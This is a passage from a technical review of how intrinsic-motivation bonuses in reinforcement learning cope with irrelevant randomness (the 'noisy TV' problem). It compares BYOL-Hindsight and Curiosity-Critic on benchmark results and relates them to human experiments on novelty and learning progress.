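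An obvious shortcut would ruin this. The generator could copy x′ into z, which would make the reconstruction perfect everywhere and reduce the bonus to zero before the agent had explored anything. To prevent this, Jarrett and colleagues require z to carry no information about the state or the action. The bonus in their theory is the average of

w‖x′ − f(x, a, z)‖² + log[p(z | x, a)/p(z)]

where w is a weight. The second term averages zero if z has the same probabilities whatever the state and action, and is positive otherwise.

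z must contain the luck and nothing else. Suppose the agent can bet on either a six or an even number. If z recorded only whether the agent won, it would contain information about the action, because a bet on an even number wins half the time and a bet on a six wins one time in six. z can instead record a number on the die, which is independent of the bet. After a lost bet on six, the generator can pick a number from 1 to 5 at random. Across wins and losses, each of the six numbers then turns up one time in six, and the same holds for the other bet.

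The networks cannot calculate these probabilities directly, so Jarrett and colleagues train a third network, the critic, to pick out the z that belongs to a given state and action from among 31 others in the same batch. If the critic does no better than guessing, z carries no information about the state and action that the critic can detect.

They prove that, with a large enough w, the theoretical bonus is at least the KL divergence between the environment and the learned model. They also prove that the bonus falls to zero once training reaches the optimum, if the networks can represent the true environment. In practice they left the second term out of the agent's reward because it stayed close to zero, so the proof does not quite cover the bonus they used.

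### The maze and Montezuma's Revenge

Jarrett and colleagues added their method to BYOL-Explore, a prediction-error agent that had performed very well on hard Atari games, and called the result BYOL-Hindsight. They first compared the two agents with each other and with RND in a small maze where the agent had to pass four blocks, using three random seeds.

| Noise | BYOL-Explore | RND | BYOL-Hindsight |
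|---|---|---|---|
| None | Explored the whole maze | Explored the whole maze, then lost interest | Explored the whole maze |
| Blocks that moved at random | Got little farther than the second block | Explored the whole maze | Explored the whole maze |
| Random pixels in a quarter of all frames | Did worse still | Did worse | Explored the whole maze after a slower start |
| Random pixels whenever the agent did nothing | Chose to do nothing, endlessly | Did much worse | Did as well as without noise |

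When random pixels appear in a quarter of all frames, the agent can neither seek nor avoid them, so in theory they don't change which policy is best. BYOL-Explore still did badly, probably because the error from the random pixels was so much larger than the error from every other source that the policy could hardly detect the rest.

In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress when it trained on the bonus alone, and only slightly more when it also received the game's reward. BYOL-Hindsight found most of the rooms in both cases. Without sticky actions, the two agents found about the same number of rooms. These results are relevant to whether sticky actions can trap an agent. Mavor-Parker and colleagues argued that they cannot, because the game repeats actions regardless of the agent's policy, but an agent can still seek the situations in which a repeated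 action matters most.

Both agents had the same unreliable controls, so the gap between them must come from the bonus. Sticky actions still hurt BYOL-Hindsight: it found about 25% fewer rooms, and its average score fell by about 75%. Jarrett and colleagues explain that it still reached distant rooms occasionally but died more often in the early ones.

This small amount of randomness had a surprisingly large effect. In the Bank Heist test, which also included sticky actions, the game repeated the previous action with a probability of 0.1. If Montezuma's Revenge used the same value, each action would add at most 0.47 bits of surprisal. One possible reason for the large effect is that BYOL-Explore adds up its prediction errors over as many as eight steps. Over eight actions, the chance of at least one repeat is 57%, and a single mistimed jump can spoil all the later predictions.

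The evidence is more limited elsewhere. BYOL-Hindsight improved on BYOL-Explore in most of the ten hardest Atari exploration games, but Jarrett and colleagues ran only one seed per game. In Bank Heist, where they ran three seeds, BYOL-Hindsight scored far higher than BYOL-Explore with and without sticky actions.

### From total improvement to a single visit

Bhaskara and Wang start from the premise that the designer of a forward model wants its predictions to improve for everything it has seen. Their ideal reward after each training step is the total decrease in error over all past transitions. This resembles the measure Schmidhuber proposed in 2006 and takes just as much computation.

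The sum simplifies if the agent does not discount the future. Suppose the model's error on one transition is 10 when the agent visits it, and 6, 3 and 1 after each of the next three training steps. The improvements are 4, 3 and 2, which add up to 9. The intermediate errors cancel, so the transition's whole contribution is the error at the visit minus the error at the end of training, 10 − 1. The same is true of every other transition, so the agent can receive the full amount at the time of the visit:

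rⁱ = e(now) − e(after training)

Bhaskara and Wang then replace the last term with the average error of a converged model, which is the noise floor if the model has enough capacity.

The agent doesn't know this final error when it makes the visit. Bhaskara and Wang therefore train a critic (a small network unrelated to the one in the hindsight method) to estimate it. One step of their method, Curiosity-Critic, runs as follows:

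1. The forward model makes a prediction, and the agent records the error.
2. The forward model trains on what happened.
3. The agent measures the updated model's error on the same observation.
4. The critic trains to predict this second error from the state and the action.
5. The bonus is the first error minus the critic's new estimate, or zero if that is negative.

The critic only has to learn how hard a place is to predict, not what will appear there, so it can learn faster than the forward model. In the grid, its estimate for the random cells came within 5% of 7.07 by step 400 of 35,000.

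But the critic learns from the model's current error, not its error after convergence. For the code that takes a thousand visits to learn, the ideal bonus is 0.25 throughout those visits, because the final error is zero. The critic learns to predict the current error of 0.25, so the actual bonus disappears long before the model learns the rule.

### Nine agents in one grid

Bhaskara and Wang compared nine ways of exploring the grid, with five random seeds each. Every agent started on the random side of the boundary and took 35,000 steps. The table gives the forward model's final error on the fixed pictures, with the standard deviation over seeds, and the share of time each agent spent among those pictures late in training. A model that predicted grey for every pixel would have an error of 7.07.

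| Bonus | Final error | Time in the fixed half |
|---|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 (± 0.15) | about 0% |
| RND on the picture | 6.84 (± 0.21) | 1.3% |
| Visit count | 5.59 (± 0.79) | 58.7% |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 (± 0.40) | 32.2% |
| None (random walk) | 2.35 (± 0.38) | 42.6% |
| RND on the position | 2.22 (± 0.11) | 52.8% |
| Critic with a separate estimate for each cell | 1.91 (± 0.07) | 32.0% |
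| Neural critic | 1.86 (± 0.08) | 70.9% |
| True noise floor (oracle) | 1.74 (± 0.06) | 95.3% |

The neural critic came close to the oracle and clearly beat every method without a critic. Its lead over the simpler critic, which kept a separate estimate for each cell, is small enough to be chance. But its model's error fell below 3 much sooner, after 13,400 steps compared with 25,300. The neural critic receives the row and column as input, so a visit to one cell also improves its estimates for others.

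The two RND agents used the same kind of bonus with different inputs. The one that saw the random pictures kept finding new ones and stayed with them. The other saw only its own position, so it could not detect the noise.

Time in the fixed half does not explain all the results. The visit-count agent spent more time there than the random walker, yet its model was far worse than the random walker's. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to time wasted on random cells, but the random walker wasted more. The order of the visits may also matter, since the model takes only one training step per visit and can forget earlier pictures.

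The random walk did well partly because the grid has no walls and the fixed half begins beside the starting point. In a maze with long corridors, a random walker would rarely reach the learnable part.

Bhaskara and Wang's bonus for one-step improvement, "Curiosity V2", is a simplified form of Schmidhuber's 1991 reward, so its failure on noise should not count against the original. Schmidhuber compared two estimates of the expected error, whereas V2 measures how much the error falls on the picture the model has just learned from. If each training step reduces that error by a tenth, a random cell with an error of 7.07 gives a bonus of about 0.7 at every visit, forever. Hou and colleagues' learning-progress method is closer to Schmidhuber's.

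The critic still partly has this problem because it learns from the same post-update errors. Once its estimate for a cell is right on average, its bonus there has the same average as V2's, apart from the effect of replacing negative values with zero. Its advantage must therefore come from steadier bonuses, sharing information between cells, or the period before its estimates are right on average.

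The noise in this grid is also unusually easy to subtract, because a model that has learned to predict grey makes exactly the same error every time. Most real noise produces errors that vary from moment to moment. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method in larger environments.

### Subtracting too little

When the estimate of the noise is too low, the agent still gets a bonus for the noise that wasn't subtracted. Even a small relative error can make this bonus larger than the one for discovering something new. The screen of 100 by 100 random pixels has a noise floor of 2,500, so an estimate that is 1% too low leaves the agent a bonus of 25 at every step, more than the 10 it might get for finding a new room.

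Replacing negative bonuses with zero can have the same effect even if the estimate is exactly right. Suppose one feature has bell-curve noise with a variance of 1. The squared error minus 1 averages zero because the positive and negative values balance. Replacing the negative values with zero raises the average to 0.48. This may partly explain why exact subtraction failed in MiniGrid, where Mavor-Parker and colleagues clipped the bonus to between 0 and 1.

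In the hindsight method, noise remains in the bonus if z is too small to hold all of it. Jarrett and colleagues used 256 numbers for z in every environment without tuning. Their reconstruction error became very small in Montezuma's Revenge but never reached zero. They point out that this leftover error is harmless if it is about the same everywhere, and their agents did not get stuck on it.

Bhaskara and Wang note that when the critic's estimate of the noise is too low, the leftover bonus draws the agent back to the noise. These visits can correct the estimate, because each one gives the critic another example. The agent leaves once the estimate is high enough.

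### Subtracting too much

An estimate that is too high isn't corrected this way, because the agent stays away from the place. Overestimates can arise early in training, when error that more training would remove is counted as noise. Bhaskara and Wang's critic overestimated the error of the fixed cells at first. Its estimate rose for about 500 steps because the forward model still predicted those cells badly, and fell only as the model learned.

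The same thing happens in the hindsight method if z contains too much information about the outcome. Jarrett and colleagues found some evidence of this in the ordinary Montezuma's Revenge, which has almost no randomness for z to capture. When they weakened the constraint that keeps z independent of the state and action, agents trained on the bonus alone explored less.

Random actions can bring an agent back to a place it has wrongly judged not worth exploring. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, 30% of all steps were random, and the fixed half was never far away. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also say that randomness in their agents' policies offset misleading bonuses. But if the misjudged place is at the end of a long corridor, a few random steps will seldom take the agent there.

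## How people respond to irrelevant randomness

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, found that people keep returning to a random region that earns them nothing, although researchers have long believed that people do not have the noisy TV problem. Seeking novelty, rather than prediction error, best explained their choices.

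### Fifty images that led nowhere

Each participant saw one image at a time on a screen and clicked one of three disks below it to move to another image. Of the 61 images in the hidden map, six formed a path to a goal. At each of these, one disk led a step forward and another led to a pair of trap images, whose only exit went back to the start of the path. Three more images were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. The other 50 made up the random region. One disk at the fourth image on the path led to any of the 50 with equal probability. Inside the region, two disks led to another random image, and the third always led back to the path.

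The region works like a television with a remote control, because participants triggered the randomness themselves. It contained no goal, but they did not know that. To make sure everyone visited it at least once, the program assigned the random action to whichever disk a participant clicked first at the fourth image.

The 63 participants each had to reach a goal five times, and each attempt counted as one episode. They knew there were three goals and what each one paid, but they reached the same goal every time, because the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million. For each participant, the program randomly set this goal's payment at 2, 3 or 4 francs. After the first episode, people who had found 4 francs had no financial reason to look for another goal, while people who had found 2 could still hope to double their pay. After exclusions, 21 people remained in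 the 2-franc group, 19 in the 3-franc group and 17 in the 4-franc group.

### How long people kept going back

During the first episode, people learned to avoid the traps and moved towards the random region. They spent about 14 percentage points more of their time there in the second half of the episode than in the first. In the later episodes, people whose known goal paid less searched longer and spent a larger share of their time in the region. The goal's reward had a correlation of about −0.5 with each measure. Since the goal each person found was a matter of chance, the hope of a better reward probably caused the difference.

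The 2-franc group's searches did not get shorter from the second episode to the fifth, though the evidence for this is only moderate (the data were 3.7 times as likely if there was no trend as if there was one). Some members of the 4-franc group also kept visiting the region, although they had nothing to gain.

Poor memory does not easily explain these visits. After the experiment, participants drew the connections between the images, and at least 75% of them correctly drew each link on the way to the end of the path. However, the 4-franc group's maps were somewhat less accurate, averaging about 0.44 compared with 0.56 in the 2-franc group, on a scale where random drawing scores 0 and a perfect map scores 1. Some of the 4-franc group's detours may therefore have been mistakes.

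Modirshanechi and colleagues excluded two people who did not finish and four who took more than three times their group's average number of actions. They considered the long searches a sign of inattention, but someone stuck on the random images would also take many actions. Three of these four had already found the 4-franc goal, so the results may understate how strongly the region with the random images could hold people.

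The researchers conclude that people explored too much, which is clearer for the 4-franc group than for the 2-franc group. Checking all 50 images for a better goal would take over 200 random draws on average, and participants typically took fewer than 100 actions per episode. It could therefore have been reasonable for the 2-franc group to keep searching in later episodes.

### What each motive predicts

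The study compares three intrinsic rewards. Novelty is the negative logarithm of an image's share of everything the agent has seen, regardless of what came before the image. An image that makes up 1% of the agent's experience has a novelty of 6.6 bits, and one that makes up 10% has 3.3 bits. Surprisal depends on how predictable an image is from the previous image and action. The 50 random images stay unpredictable, so each still has a surprisal of about 5.6 bits after a thousand viewings. Information gain shrinks as the agent learns where each action leads.

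Modirshanechi and colleagues simulated 500 agents for each of three curiosity rewards, and another 500 that clicked at random. The agents had perfect memories and received no reward for reaching the goal. The researchers tuned the curious agents to find the goal as fast as possible in the first episode.

| Agent | Median actions in the first episode | Share of time in the random region in later episodes |
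|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 57 | Fell |
| Novelty | 68 | Rose |
| Surprisal | 74 | Rose |
| Random clicks | 236 | Stayed small |

By the fifth episode, more than half of the surprisal agents failed to leave the region within 3,000 actions.

The novelty agents, by contrast, went there because the region holds most of what there is to see (50 of the 58 images that are not goals), like the noisy room in Bastankhah and colleagues' maze. Each walk to the goal also makes the path more familiar, while each of the 50 random images remains fairly rare.

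A novelty agent would find 50 images in a fixed order just as attractive as the same images in a random order. It would lose interest in a television that switched at random between two pictures, because it would soon have seen both many times. A surprisal agent would still get 1 bit from every switch. The experiment included neither kind of region, so randomness always came with many rarely seen images. The experiment therefore shows that people stayed attracted to a random place, but it can't show whether the randomness was the reason.

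### How novelty won the comparison

None of the simulated curious agents behaved quite like the 2-franc group, whose searches stayed the same length. Modirshanechi and colleagues therefore fitted three fuller models, each combining one intrinsic reward with the monetary reward. The balance between the two rewards could change after the first episode and differ between groups. A fourth model had no intrinsic reward and explored only because its initial reward estimates for untried actions were high.

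The researchers fitted each model to two thirds of the participants and tested how well it predicted the choices of the rest. Testing on separate participants matters because extra parameters can make a model fit old data better without improving its predictions. The models with an intrinsic reward had 27 adjustable parameters, and the fourth had 19.

The novelty model best explained most participants' behaviour, and it ranked first in each of the three groups. Information gain came second. The novelty model correctly predicted over 40% of clicks in the first episode and over 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers checked their method on artificial data generated from each of the four models, and it identified the right model every time.

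Fading alone does not explain why information gain fit people's behavior worse. The fitted models could forget by multiplying their old counts of an action's results by a factor κ at each new result. If κ is 0.9, the total count for an action never exceeds 10, so the model never becomes certain and keeps gaining a little information from random outcomes. An information-gain model with such forgetting could also have kept returning to the region.

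The novelty model is only the best of the four compared, and the surprisal and information-gain models also roughly reproduced several of the main patterns. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe their models as tools for summarising data and say they cannot confidently claim that the novelty model reflects how people think. They expect their conclusion about information gain to hold for learning progress too, but they did not fit a model based on learning progress.

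### People who track their own progress

Other experiments did measure learning progress. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people guessed which of two foods each cartoon monster liked. The monsters belonged to four families. Three families followed rules of increasing difficulty, and the fourth had random answers. After 15 compulsory guesses for each family, participants made 250 guesses about families of their own choice.

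One group was told to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test, while the other could choose as it liked. The table shows how each group divided its guesses.

| Family | Told to learn | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Second easiest | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Hardest learnable | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

People who were free to choose picked the random family about as often as expected by chance, and people who were trying to learn picked it more often than any other family.

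The evidence for learning progress comes from differences between individuals. Ten and colleagues modelled each person's choices using their accuracy over the last 15 guesses about a family and the change in accuracy within those 15. A model with both quantities described more than 70% of people better than a model with either one alone. Some people mainly followed progress, while others mainly sought families where their accuracy was low. The progress followers chose the random family less, and 64% of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the others. But nobody assigned people to these strategies, so better learners may have been more likely to notice their progress.

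Tracking progress over so few guesses is also unreliable. If someone guesses at random, the difference in accuracy between two halves of seven or eight guesses each has a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, so a lucky run can look like learning. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue that the measure should ignore whether performance went up or down. As with the absolute value in Schmidhuber's 1991 paper, such a measure ignores noise only if the averaging is done before the absolute value is taken.

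Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, studied when people leave one activity for another. Their 55 participants guessed where one of three characters would reappear from behind a hedge, with no reward for a correct guess, and could switch characters at any time. An increase of one standard deviation in learning progress reduced the odds of switching by about 12%. When people did switch, the same increase in expected progress raised the odds of choosing a character by 27%, while an equal increase in novelty more than doubled those odds. The influence of novelty weakened over time.

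Participants did not get better at predicting the noisiest character, and they liked it least. However, its hiding places still clustered around an average position that people could learn, so the experiment did not test whether they would leave pure noise.

Novelty and learning progress can evidently guide the same person. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) report that four-year-olds preferred activities that were more novel and offered more learning progress. *Perceptual Novelty Drives Early Exploration in a Bottom‐Up Manner* reports that novelty can increase young children's exploration even when it is separate from uncertainty.

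### Task length, instructions and expected reward

People stayed with randomness more in some experiments than in others, and the supply of new things seems to matter more than the length of the task. Four monster families soon become familiar, but a participant in the random region could still come across a new image after a hundred draws. Task length probably does not explain the difference. The hedge game lasted 74 guesses on average and the monster game 250, yet the group told to learn favoured the random monsters throughout the longer game. People who mainly sought low accuracy even turned to them more after about 80 guesses.

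*More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* finds that the effort people expect does not change how curious they are, but this finding does not show how long they will keep clicking.

Instructions clearly matter. Ten and colleagues assigned them at random, and the instruction to learn increased the random family's share of guesses by 13.5 percentage points, or about 34 of 250 guesses. This is understandable, because a person preparing for a test on four subjects has good reason to practise their worst one.

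Expected reward had a similarly clear effect in the experiment with the francs, which again randomly assigned people to expect larger or smaller rewards. But it cannot explain why some people in the 4-franc group kept exploring. Money also cannot explain the choices in the monster game, which paid everyone one dollar regardless of performance. Because the studies differ in several ways, nobody can yet say how much each factor contributes. One useful experiment would offer people a random region with only two pictures after they had found the best goal. If they kept visiting it, novelty would be a poor explanation.

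### What human choices can say about artificial bonuses

Comparing people with simulated agents can show which intrinsic rewards produce human-like behaviour. In the experiment with the francs, agents given a surprisal bonus often could not leave the random region, while nearly all participants finished all five episodes. This is evidence that people do not explore by maximising prediction error alone.

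Artificial agents should not necessarily seek novelty just because people seem to. In the simulations, agents rewarded only for novelty spent more and more time in a region that contained no goal. Modirshanechi and colleagues consider the human behaviour suboptimal and compare it to endless scrolling on social media.

Attraction to randomness does not always prevent learning. In the monster game, the group told to learn wasted more guesses on the random family but still reached a slightly higher average accuracy by the end, 78.7% compared with 75.6%. They also spent less time on the easiest monsters, which they could master quickly. A preference for difficult tasks can help a learner overall even if some of the tasks are impossible to learn, provided the learner does not stay with the impossible ones too long.

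Mistakes also had only minor consequences in all these experiments. People could leave the random region with a single click on a disk that never changed, and a wasted step lost them only a little time. Modirshanechi and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for time or actions in future work, which would show whether people still make the detour when it is penalized.
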